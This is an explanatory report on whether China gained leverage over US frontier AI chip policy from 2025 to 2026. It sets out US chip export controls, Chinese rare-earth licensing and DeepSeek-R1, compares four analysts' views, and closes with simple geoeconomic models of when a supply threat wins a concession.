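# Beijing's leverage over US frontier AI policy: DeepSeek and rare-earth controls, 2025 to 2026

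## AI chips, rare earths and export controls

The United States and China each hold a strong position in a supply chain that the other cannot soon replace. American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands design and make most of the chips used for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Chinese companies refine most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and make nearly all of the strong magnets that contain them. Both governments use export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Washington has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Beijing has required licences to export several rare earths since April 2025. During 2025 the two governments discussed both sets of controls in the same trade talks, and analysts still disagree about how much influence this gave Beijing over American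 AI policy.

### Why frontier AI depends on a few chipmakers

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters through many small calculations. Graphics processing units (GPUs) can do thousands of these at once, so developers link large numbers of them in data centres and run them for weeks or months. Akimitsu (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain has become, that the computation used in training has doubled roughly every six months in the deep-learning era.

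Only a few firms supply each step of making such a chip. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them; Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share at about 86 percent. Factories in Taiwan make 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the parts that calculate. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the logic chip and feeds it data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of the packaging that joins the two. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Several of these steps are chokepoints, stages of a supply chain that one country or firm dominates and others cannot soon replace.

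Most of the factories that make AI chips are outside the United States, but they rely on American tools and software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, uses that reliance as a basis for regulating foreign production. Under its foreign-produced direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment.

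### The US chip controls, October 2022 to January 2025

Before 2022 Washington mostly restricted named Chinese companies, such as the telecoms firm Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting chip exports to buyers anywhere in China, based on what the chips could do. The rule also covered the equipment for making such chips. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) records that the rule's stated aim was to limit China's ability to "obtain advanced computing chips" and to develop its own.

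After the 2022 rule restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply. It cut the speed of the link between GPUs from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained both its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which complied with the rules when Nvidia introduced it.

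BIS concluded that the permitted chips could still train models close to the cutting edge, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 17 October 2023 BIS therefore tightened the test to cover a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, computing power per unit of area), so slowing a chip's link to other chips no longer exempted it. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100. Its fewer computing cores made it weak for training, but its fast memory made it fairly good for inference (running a finished model).

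The next gap was high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms could still buy in huge volumes because the earlier rules had concentrated on logic chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In December 2024 BIS imposed controls on exports of that memory to all of China and added 140 entities to the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, which aimed to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. It exempted the United States and 18 partners from licensing, limited computing power for most other countries, and left license applications for China, Russia and North Korea under a presumption of denial. It also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed AI models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

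BIS sets technical limits on chip exports, and Nvidia designs chips to fall just within them. As a result, there is nearly always a chip near the limit that a president can allow or forbid without changing the rest of the controls. BIS can also act quickly. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), an audit for Congress, it issued the main rules of 2022 and 2023 in a form that let it enforce them before public comment closed, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling.

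### Rare earths from mine to magnet

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in deposits worth mining. They are also hard to separate because they are chemically similar. The International Energy Agency estimates that permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of rare-earth consumption by value. The main type combines neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium so that the magnet keeps its strength when hot. These magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, weapons and data-centre equipment.

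Turning rare-earth ore into magnets takes several demanding steps. Miners concentrate the ore, and chemical plants separate the mixture into individual oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metals and alloys. Magnet makers then press the alloy powder and sinter it, which means heating it until it fuses. China's share is largest at the end of the chain. The mining total below comes from *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), the US Geological Survey's annual summary, and the newest refining figure comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

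| Stage | China's share of world output | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | about 69% | 2025 | Johnston |
| Mining, magnet metals only | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Refining | 85%, down from over 90% in 2023 | 2025 | IEA |
| Sintered magnets | 94%, up from about 50% in 2005 | 2024 | IEA |

The mining share rests on China's official quota of 270,000 tons out of a world total of 390,000, so it leaves out undocumented production.

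A mine alone gives a country little protection if it can't refine the ore. The United States was the second-largest producer in 2025, with 51,000 tons, and a net exporter of mineral concentrates. Yet by Johnston's estimate, net imports met 67 percent of its consumption of rare-earth compounds and metals. Ore that can't be refined at home has to go abroad, and for years much of it went to China. New refiners also face a shortage of know-how and machinery. China banned exports of its processing technology in 2023, as the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* notes, and few firms elsewhere sell the equipment.

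China's share of rare-earth refining is falling as new projects start in the United States and output rises in Malaysia. The IEA projects a share of 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Magnet production outside China lags well behind mining, with planned production equal to only a third of the mine output the agency expects there by 2035.

Buyers risk far more from losing their supply of rare earths than from paying a higher price. Akimitsu gives the standard result that, for a small rise in an input's price, a product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. The IEA estimates that rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, so even a doubling of their price would add less than 1 percent to the cost of the car. But a carmaker that cannot get rare-earth magnets and has no substitute design ready cannot finish the car.

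### Who decides in Washington and Beijing

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the president controls exports that have both civilian and military uses, and BIS writes the regulations and decides licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the government used these powers for the H200, an Nvidia chip considerably more powerful than the H20. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the government. In January 2026 he imposed a matching import tariff, and BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The payment may be unlawful because the 2018 act bars fees for export licences,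 but the chip companies with the clearest grounds to sue also want the licences.

Other American actors have narrower roles. The Treasury restricts US investment in Chinese advanced chips and some kinds of AI. Congress can take back the powers it delegated, and H.R. 6875 would require its approval for each licence to sell certain chips to China. Without legislation, members can still write letters and hold hearings. Nvidia has no formal role but has plenty of access to policymakers. BIS licensed sales of its H20 chip to China in August 2025, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Advocates of such sales argue that they keep Chinese firms reliant on American technology, while opponents reply that they fill the gap in China's chip supply that the controls were meant to create.

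Beijing's decision-making is much less visible to outsiders than Washington's. President Xi Jinping and the Communist Party leadership set the policy towards Washington, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announces controls and issues export licences. MOFCOM can slow or speed up those licences without a new law, much as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can with its own. Other Chinese agencies also apply pressure. China's market regulator ruled in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the terms of an earlier merger approval, and its internet regulator raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 chip soon after Washington cleared it for export. The Congressional Research Service interprets both the mineral controls and the antitrust cases as ways to push back and retaliate against US export controls.

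### Telling leverage from influence

Leverage is the ability to get another government to change a decision by threatening a loss or offering relief from one. Control of a chokepoint can give a government leverage, but only if it uses that control to make such threats or offers. China briefly halted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands. *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (Klimek, Baum and colleagues, 2025) treats this episode as the moment the world noticed China's position in rare earths.

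Influence without a demand is an effect on another government's beliefs or choices without a threat or request. DeepSeek-R1 is the obvious example. The company released it in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Share prices fell and American officials changed their arguments, but Beijing had attached no condition to the release, so even a large change in US policy in response would not have been a concession.

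Four questions separate the two in any given episode:

1. Was there a threat? Beijing must have imposed or signalled a loss, or offered to lift one. A large market share by itself does not count.
2. Was there a demand? The best evidence is a stated exchange. On 27 June 2025, according to Caixin's *China, U.S. Race to Deny the Other Economic Leverage* (2025), MOFCOM said it would approve eligible export applications in return for Washington's lifting "a series of restrictive measures".
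3. Did policy move? The thing to look for is a concession, a policy that one side drops, delays or softens and would otherwise have kept. Changes in rules and licences count here even when no goods follow. A Commerce official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
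4. Would it have moved anyway? Nvidia's lobbying, the promise of revenue and the White House's own wish to export American AI all pushed towards looser controls.

The last question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe 2025 without the rare-earth controls. Useful evidence includes timing, signs that officials had planned a change before any threat arrived, and comparisons with other cases. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, chiefly added limits on countries with no comparable leverage over magnet supplies. The Trump administration still scrapped it, which suggests that its interest in selling chips had partly domestic origins. A government may also impose a control partly to trade it away. BIS placed licence requirements on chip-design software in May 2025 and lifted them in July, and counting that as a full concession would overstate what Washington gave up.

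### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, and US technology shares fall.
- April 2025: China starts licensing exports of seven rare earths; Washington requires a licence for Nvidia's H20.
- June to July 2025: after talks in London, China resumes magnet licences and BIS lifts its curbs on chip-design software.
- August 2025: BIS licenses H20 sales to China, with 15 percent of proceeds going to the US government.
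- September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, extending export restrictions to firms at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.
- October 2025: China adds five rare earths to its controls and extends them to some foreign-made goods.
- 30 October 2025: the two governments agree a trade truce, under which they suspend the October controls and the Affiliates Rule; China's April controls stay.
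- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, and the BIS rule follows in January.
- September 2026: a summit extends the truce by two months, as reported in The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS prolongs its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), and China extends its own until January.
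- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen with their disputes over AI chips unresolved, reports Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
- December 2026: the truce enters its last full month before the January deadlines.

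## Four views of Beijing's leverage

Analysts mostly agree on what happened in 2025 but disagree about what influenced Washington's decisions. In December 2025, *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) asked 79 former US officials and China specialists how well Beijing had used its rare-earth restrictions as a negotiating tool. More than two-thirds answered that China had played its hand well, and 23 percent thought it had overplayed it. The question did not cover what China had gained. Four views on that recur in the debate, and some people hold parts of more than one.

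### Beijing gained a hold over chip policy

For decades American officials refused to discuss export controls in trade talks. Christopher Padilla, an export control official under George W. Bush, told the New York Times that Chinese negotiators had asked one administration after another to roll the controls back. American officials usually replied that the controls were a national security matter. The newspaper's *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths*, published after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, quotes Padilla as saying the controls had become "a tradable item in the relationship". The Biden administration had also tended to present its controls as not open to negotiation, according to CSIS's *London Calling*, though it never held talks with China as wide-ranging as Trump's.

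The main evidence of Beijing's leverage is the pause in the Affiliates Rule. In the Foreign Affairs essay *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China*, Levin (2026) adds that Washington agreed not to impose new export controls aimed specifically at Chinese entities, a trade that would have been "unthinkable a year earlier".

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, gives the most developed version of the argument. In Bloomberg's *Trump Touts Rare-Earth Win in Talks Showing Xi’s Strong Hand* (2025), McGuire described China's October controls as an attempt to deter further American controls. He called Washington's decision to roll back its own controls in response a "dangerous precedent". The truce froze new controls on both sides, but McGuire thinks the freeze favours China. American controls target particular chips and companies, so they lose effect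 unless BIS keeps updating them.

McGuire had used the Affiliates Rule to illustrate the problem three weeks earlier, when he spoke to Schneider and Ottinger (2025) on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD*. He regarded extending the blacklist to subsidiaries as ordinary maintenance. If Beijing answers each update by cutting off rare earths, Washington must either live with controls that no longer work or accept another trade fight. He also warned against retaliating with measures that Washington wanted anyway on security grounds, because a deal would remove them and Beijing would escalate again if Washington tried to bring them back.

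Democrats in Congress objected to the bargaining itself in July 2025, when the administration eased its restrictions on the H20 and linked that decision to the magnet talks. "Export controls are not bargaining chips," Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). They pointed out that the law provides for export controls to protect national security and advance foreign policy. If the H20 had endangered the country in April, they argued, the administration was now letting China buy a dangerous chip. If it had not, the government had restricted a major American company to gain an advantage in tariff talks. They argued that in either case foreign governments would conclude that the controls were negotiable, and allies would doubt American sincerity when Washington next asked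 them to impose their own.

Jonathan Czin, a former China director at the National Security Council, argues in Foreign Affairs' *How Xi Played Trump* (2025) that Beijing knows Washington has strong leverage of its own but expects fear of a backlash at home to keep Washington from using it. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told Bloomberg that a few carmakers and soybean farmers who depended on China were dictating policy to the whole government. Burnham (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), saw the same fear of a backlash in Washington's willingness to sell more advanced chips in December 2025. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a technology détente.

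On this view, Beijing's leverage depends on American resolve as much as on Chinese magnets, so a different White House might break it. McGuire believes the United States has escalation dominance in technology, meaning that it can raise the stakes in ways that hurt China more. He proposed requiring licences for advanced chips sold to China from 1 December 2025, when China's own new requirement was due to begin, and thought both would very likely then disappear. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, was less confident in the same interview. The White House had reacted sharply that spring when car production was at risk, and Miller suspects Beijing can tolerate more economic pain than Washington.

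Those who think Beijing has leverage expect it to keep using it. RANE's *U.S.-China Framework to Implement Trade Deal Will Only Temporarily Ease Tensions* (June 2025) predicted that discussing technology restrictions would encourage China to press for more. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* expected Beijing to use rare-earth controls again if necessary. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*, Evan Medeiros forecast that Washington would not try to deny China technology in 2026. Czin thinks Xi will accept the concessions he receives and wait, because Xi believes time favours China.

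Czin treats 2025 as a natural experiment in whether American concessions can produce a détente, and finds that they achieved very little. Lasting Chinese concessions in return would be evidence against his view, and Beijing's failure to respond to a major new American chip control would be evidence against McGuire's. The administration disputes the whole account. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that Beijing was using American measures as a pretext for seeking economic control.

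### Each side can hurt the other, so both hold back

Other analysts see the truce as a form of deterrence. In *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) adapt the nuclear idea of mutually assured destruction to economic disruption. The American threat over chips and the Chinese threat over rare earths need not be equal, as long as the weaker side can threaten enough disruption to deter the stronger one from attacking.

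According to Natalucci and Rebucci, if only the United States could coerce, Washington would escalate, China would accommodate and retaliate only symbolically, and companies would talk only about American restrictions. If both countries were vulnerable, each would answer the other in kind, and both would then stand down while keeping their legal powers. They find that 2025 fits the second pattern, since both governments suspended their autumn measures without revoking them.

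They also counted mentions of export restrictions in companies' earnings calls around the world. American technology restrictions dominated from 2019 to late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap between them and Chinese rare-earth restrictions had narrowed to single-digit percentage points. The count is good evidence that executives had begun to worry about Beijing's controls, but much weaker evidence about what restrained either government. Because the comparison is with American dominance, the count also cannot distinguish mutual restraint from a Chinese advantage.

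In February 2025, two months before the April rare-earth controls, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote of the prospect of "mutually assured disruption". It contrasted China with the Soviet Union, whose economy was separate from America's when the Cold War began, so neither superpower could gain much by withholding supplies. China and the United States still trade enough to do each other serious damage.

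Da Wei directs a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yenching Academy's *China-US Relations* (2026) reports on a lecture he gave that April, in which he described the Chinese countermeasures of 2025 as a response to seven or eight years of American disruption. He argues that each country can now deter the other from applying maximum pressure, and he expects relative stability in the coming years. He counts five shocks to the relationship since 2018, each followed by a recovery. He lists both DeepSeek and the rare-earth controls among the events that gave Beijing the initiative in 2025, but he attributes the deterrent balance to rare earths. In September, in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente*, Da (2026) described the "strategic stability" that Trump and Xi had endorsed in May as a new equilibrium.

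Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington misjudged its position. American officials reasoned that China had more to lose because it sold more to the United States than it bought. In Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), a translated interview from a magazine published under China's foreign ministry, Wu argues that vulnerability depends more on whether a supply can be replaced. He expects Washington to weigh the consequences more carefully before it acts against China. He also believes that the initiative has begun to shift towards Beijing, a view that goes somewhat beyond mutual restraint. Shi reports in *How China and the US can coexist peacefully* that a Chinese state think tank prefers the term "strategic stalemate".

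Few who hold this view think the balance is comfortable. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, point out that fear of disruption gives both governments a reason to reduce their dependence, and that they would lose that fear if they succeeded. They expected the truce to hold into 2026, with periodic flare-ups, because China's rare-earth leverage meant that stricter American export controls would do the US more harm. Natalucci and Rebucci call the balance "unstable stability" and expect the rivalry to move into standards, subsidies and pressure on third countries.

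Natalucci and Rebucci think deterrence would end with American independence in rare earths, which they put at least five years away, and with Chinese chips comparable to Western ones. They cite estimates that China needs another 5 to 10 years to produce its own chip-design software or the most advanced chip-printing machines. Kelly and Hirson say deterrence could end sooner if a Chinese AI breakthrough more serious than DeepSeek pushed Washington to tighten its controls during the truce. Deterrence would also look doubtful if one government used its controls in full and the other gave in.

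### Washington had its own reasons

The officials who reopened chip sales also made a commercial case for them. In July 2025 Lutnick said that Washington should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Gordon, *U.S.-China chip war*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not want Huawei to set the technical standard in emerging markets. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) that selling the H20 would make it harder for Huawei to gain global market share.

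The argument depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, which is easier to use and maintain than Huawei's newer equivalent. Each Nvidia sale keeps a Chinese customer on CUDA and denies Huawei both revenue and a user who might help improve its platform. A total ban on sales would give Huawei its home market and a base for expanding abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a change in US chip-control doctrine. Biden's "freeze-in-place" controls held China to a fixed level of chip while American technology moved ahead. Under a "sliding scale", Washington permits China better chips as Huawei's own chips improve. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), Daniel Castro takes the commercial side of the debate, contending that tight restrictions hurt the United States. He heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose funders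 include corporations.

Nvidia's access to the president is central to this explanation. Jensen Huang met Trump on 10 July 2025, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20. In their letter, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cited a New York Times report that Trump had made up his mind by the end of the hour-long meeting. They also blamed the trade talks, so the letter contains evidence for two explanations. Money probably mattered less at the start, since the government's 15 percent share came in August, after the decision to grant licences. Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum Group described the share to Gordon as an add-on that would raise revenue.

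Hardly anyone says rare earths were irrelevant. In The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*, Sacks himself gave two reasons for selling some chips to China: competition with Huawei, and the fact that Washington would have to "reciprocate in some way" as long as it needed things from China. Rhodium Group likewise reads the H20 decision as both a success for Nvidia's persuasion and an implicit admission that Chinese coercion worked.

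If domestic reasons were decisive, the chips Washington allows should track Huawei's progress more closely than they track the flow of rare-earth magnets. Rhodium Group also expected controls on chipmaking equipment to survive, because a company competing with Huawei gains nothing from helping it make chips. It separates these "foundational" controls, meant to hold back Chinese chip production, from "transactional" ones imposed for bargaining, such as the brief curbs on chip-design software. The H20 restriction is hard to place in either group.

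The strategy also needs willing buyers, and Rhodium Group doubted that Beijing would leave Chinese companies free to choose. A sliding scale gives Beijing an extra reason to fund domestic chips, because each improvement in them pushes Washington to permit the sale of something better. Sacks had doubts too, soon after Trump agreed to allow H200 sales. "They're rejecting our chips," he said on 12 December 2025, four days after that decision, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Even if Chinese refusals show that selling doesn't work, the strategy could still have been the real motive for allowing sales.

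### The hold is temporary and narrow

The last group accepts that Beijing won something in 2025 but doubts that it won much or can keep winning. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that US chip controls would outlast China's rare-earth controls if both sides used them to the full, because rare earths are a single-use weapon while chip controls renew themselves.

Camba compares the two on five counts, starting with durability. A rare-earth cutoff does the most harm at the start, because high prices and alarm then draw public and private money into new mines and refineries. The West, which has ore and knows the refining chemistry, can also replace Chinese rare earths more easily than Chinese companies can replace frontier chips. Smuggling does not close that gap. Camba cites a median estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024, equal to 6 to 10 percent of its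 AI computing capacity.

Third, he argues that American controls are more precise, because they can single out chips above a set performance, whereas a rare-earth ban also raises costs for magnet makers inside China. His fourth point is about feedback, since each Chinese cutoff strengthens American support for other suppliers, while each permitted chip sale helps pay for Nvidia's next generation. Finally, he considers what each government must spend to keep its position, and argues that pollution and clean-up costs are eroding China's price advantage. Camba concedes that Beijing's threat secured the pause in the Affiliates Rule, and that dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace than the lighter metals.

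Miller adds that even an unused threat weakens over time, because buyers start building their own refineries. He therefore guesses that rare earths are a chokepoint only in the short run. McGuire agrees on this point and thinks that with serious political commitment, substantial production outside China could start within one to two years. Most specialists surveyed by Lin and colleagues expect a longer wait. Only 11 percent thought China's dominance could end in one or two years, while 52 percent said China might be able to use its dominance for up to five more years, and 30 percent for more than ten.

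Japan's experience after the 2010 cutoff supports either side. Camba cites it as proof that coercion creates new suppliers. Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce* notes that Japan still buys 60 percent of its rare-earth imports from China, and suggests that a pause in Chinese controls weakens the case for investing elsewhere. Beijing can also put pressure on new suppliers. It blacklisted two American rare-earth companies in June 2026, according to FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026).

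The argument that Beijing's leverage is narrow starts with the concessions Washington withheld. Trump left Busan without approving sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation of chips, and Kelly and Hirson judged that he had accepted the need to protect America's lead in computing power. In May 2026, NCAFP (2026) considered Washington unlikely to meet China's core requests, which included easing high-tech export controls.

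Those who put AI capability first argue that America's lead matters far more than any concession so far. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that American chip production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, roughly 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. Chinese researchers feel the shortage of chips. House testimony published by FDD (2026) quotes Lin Junyang of Alibaba, who put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most.

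The same shortage can support the opposite conclusion, because extra chips help a country most when it has few. Rhodium Group makes this point about the H20, which would help China run AI models across its economy.

If Washington approved Blackwell sales in return for magnets, that would be strong evidence against the view that Beijing's leverage is narrow. Camba's claim about how long the leverage will last is harder to test, because he already allows for a "reversal shock", in which allied projects falter and China recovers some ground, and says any such gains would be temporary. Miller's guess is easier to check, because it would be wrong if buyers still could not replace Chinese refining after several years of trying.

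The table shows where the four accounts differ on matters of fact and what each would lead one to expect.

| Question | Beijing gained a hold | Mutual restraint | Washington's own reasons | Temporary, narrow hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Washington ease controls? | It feared losing rare earths | Each side feared the other's next move | Nvidia's lobbying, revenue, rivalry with Huawei | Rare-earth pressure, but at limited cost |
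| Will it impose major new chip controls? | Rarely, while Beijing can threaten supplies | Both sides will hold back, with flare-ups | That depends on Huawei's progress | Yes, as other suppliers open |
| Which chips will China be allowed to buy? | Better ones, as Beijing presses for more | No clear prediction | Chips that keep Nvidia competitive with Huawei | Older ones, never the best |
| How long will rare earths matter? | As long as Washington avoids retaliating | At least five years | They are secondary | A few years |

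## How a supply threat wins a concession

The four accounts of 2025 rest on different guesses about how much a government will give up to keep a supply flowing. Economists and political scientists have studied that question since the Second World War, and their answers can help us judge what concessions Beijing could win through its position in the magnet market.

### Dependence as a source of power

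The economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain as much leverage as possible over its neighbours, and published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains his argument that voluntary trade can benefit both sides unequally, and that political power grows out of this inequality.

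In *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), a model of the world trade network, the side that can better do without the trading relationship has more power. That is usually the larger economy, because the same lost trade is a smaller fraction of its activity. But when two economies are within a factor of two of each other in size, as the United States and China are at market exchange rates, the smaller one has more power in nearly one pair in four. The trade balance turns out to be a poor guide to power, as Wu Xinbo argued. Ernest Liu and David Yang find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than its size would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). These findings cover whole economies, so they can't show how much leverage rare earths alone provide.

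*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Systems such as bank messaging and the internet grow around a few hubs, partly because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or shut others out (their "chokepoint effect"), but only if it has domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. With its allies' agreement, the United States could do both through SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. On the internet it could gather information, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

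Rare earths only partly fit this theory. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from bilateral dependence, an older idea in which one country relies on another for a particular good and has no substitute supplier. A carmaker waiting for Chinese magnets is closer to bilateral dependence. Still, China's licensing system has the institutions that the network theory requires, and Beijing learns who needs what from applications that name the final customer. The October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods would also have applied in third countries, much as American chip rules do.

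### When the target gives in

In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), a target complies only if complying leaves it better off than refusing. The most a sender can demand is therefore set by the loss it can threaten. For a threat to cut off a supply, a simple version of the rule needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that the sender carries out the threat, c the damage per month, and T the number of months until substitutes arrive. The target yields when

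cost of the demand < p × c × T

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the demand would cost the target 30, that p is 0.5, that c is 10 and that T is 12. The expected loss is 60, so the target yields. Now suppose the supplier's market share is the same but the target has stored eight months' supply. The damage would start eight months into the cutoff and last only four months. The expected loss falls to 20, so the target refuses.

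The damage depends heavily on how easily buyers can switch. Clayton and colleagues derive a formula for the loss from a complete cutoff:

loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the threatened goods, σ measures how readily the target can replace them with other inputs, and β reflects returns to scale. If β is 1 and the goods account for 1 percent of spending, the target loses about half a percent of its output when σ is 3, which means switching is fairly easy. It loses about 10 percent when σ is 1.1. The formula no longer applies when σ is 1 or below, because production stops without the threatened goods, as it does for a carmaker that has no substitute for a magnet.

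Power also falls quickly once a supplier loses complete control. According to Clayton and colleagues, a target that depends on one supplier for 95 percent of an input has almost no alternative, while at 85 percent it has meaningful options. In their version of the formula for a single category of input, such as payment services, Ω is the sender's share of that category. A fall in that share from 95 to 85 percent removes about 37 percent of the threatened loss, and a further fall to 75 percent removes only another 17 percent of the original loss. China's 94 percent share of magnet output is near the top of that range. Klimek and colleagues put its share of refining at more than 91 percent in 2024, while the International Energy Agency puts it at 85 percent for 2025. Shares of world output are only a rough guide, since a particular buyer may depend on China for everything, but the comparison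 suggests that magnets give Beijing more leverage than refined oxides do.

The time it takes to replace an input, T, depends on why the input is scarce. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) lists rare earths with oil and gas as goods that may be strategic because of physical constraints. Akimitsu compares reserves, production and refining, and finds that reserves are the least concentrated and refining the most. Both can be true, since a magnet may have no good chemical substitute even though other countries could learn to make it. But if the concentration is in factories, governments can shorten T by paying for new ones.

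How much a government minds making a concession matters as much as the strength of the threat. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two rival powers that trade with each other. In the model, Washington weighs two effects of selling advanced chips to China. The sales bring American firms profit and may help them grow, but they also help Chinese firms build AI products that compete with American ones abroad, which gives other countries an alternative if Washington threatens to cut them off. A president who cares mostly about the profit will have little objection to the sales, so even a weak threat could tip the decision. A concession is therefore poor evidence of strong leverage unless one also knows how much the government minded making it.

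### Why a target may doubt the threat

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the sender too. A government that stops exports has to find other buyers, perhaps at lower prices, and its own firms lose sales. Once the target has refused, the sender may prefer to back down, and a target that foresees this will estimate a lower p. In the invented example, p must exceed 0.25 for the target to yield. If the sender's likely losses lower p from 0.5 to 0.3, the target's expected loss is 36, which is still enough to make it yield.

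A counter-threat can change the target's decision. If the target can answer a cutoff with one of its own, and this reduces p to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 24 and the target refuses. Counter-threats are stronger when a government can combine several of them. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* treats such "joint threats" as the main source of power and gives the example of a government that suspends access to dollar finance and blocks semiconductors at the same time. The United States can threaten both. Whether that restrains Beijing depends on whether Beijing believes Washington would accept the retaliation, and McGuire and Miller disagreed on this point.

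Clayton and colleagues note, however, that a government that repeatedly threatens many countries has a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so costs more than it gains, because backing down would encourage the others to refuse its demands. Beijing's treatment of one country can therefore affect how seriously another takes its threats.

A threat must also come with a believable promise not to carry it out if the target complies, because a target that expects a cutoff either way gains nothing by complying. Strictly, then, p should be the chance of a cutoff after refusal minus the chance after compliance. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.3, conceding reduces the risk by only 0.2, which is worth 24 in the example, and the target does better to refuse. Those who expect Beijing to return with new demands are in effect arguing that Washington has overestimated how much its concessions reduce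 the risk of a cutoff.

### Why a slow licence can beat a ban

A complete ban does the most damage per month, but it also ends the sender's sales and convinces buyers that they need another supplier. Slow licensing does less damage and is easier to sustain. To continue with invented numbers, suppose a ban would cost the target 10 a month for 12 months, but the target thinks it only 20 percent likely. The expected loss is 24. If delays would cost 5 a month over the same period and the target thinks them 80 percent likely, the expected loss is 48.

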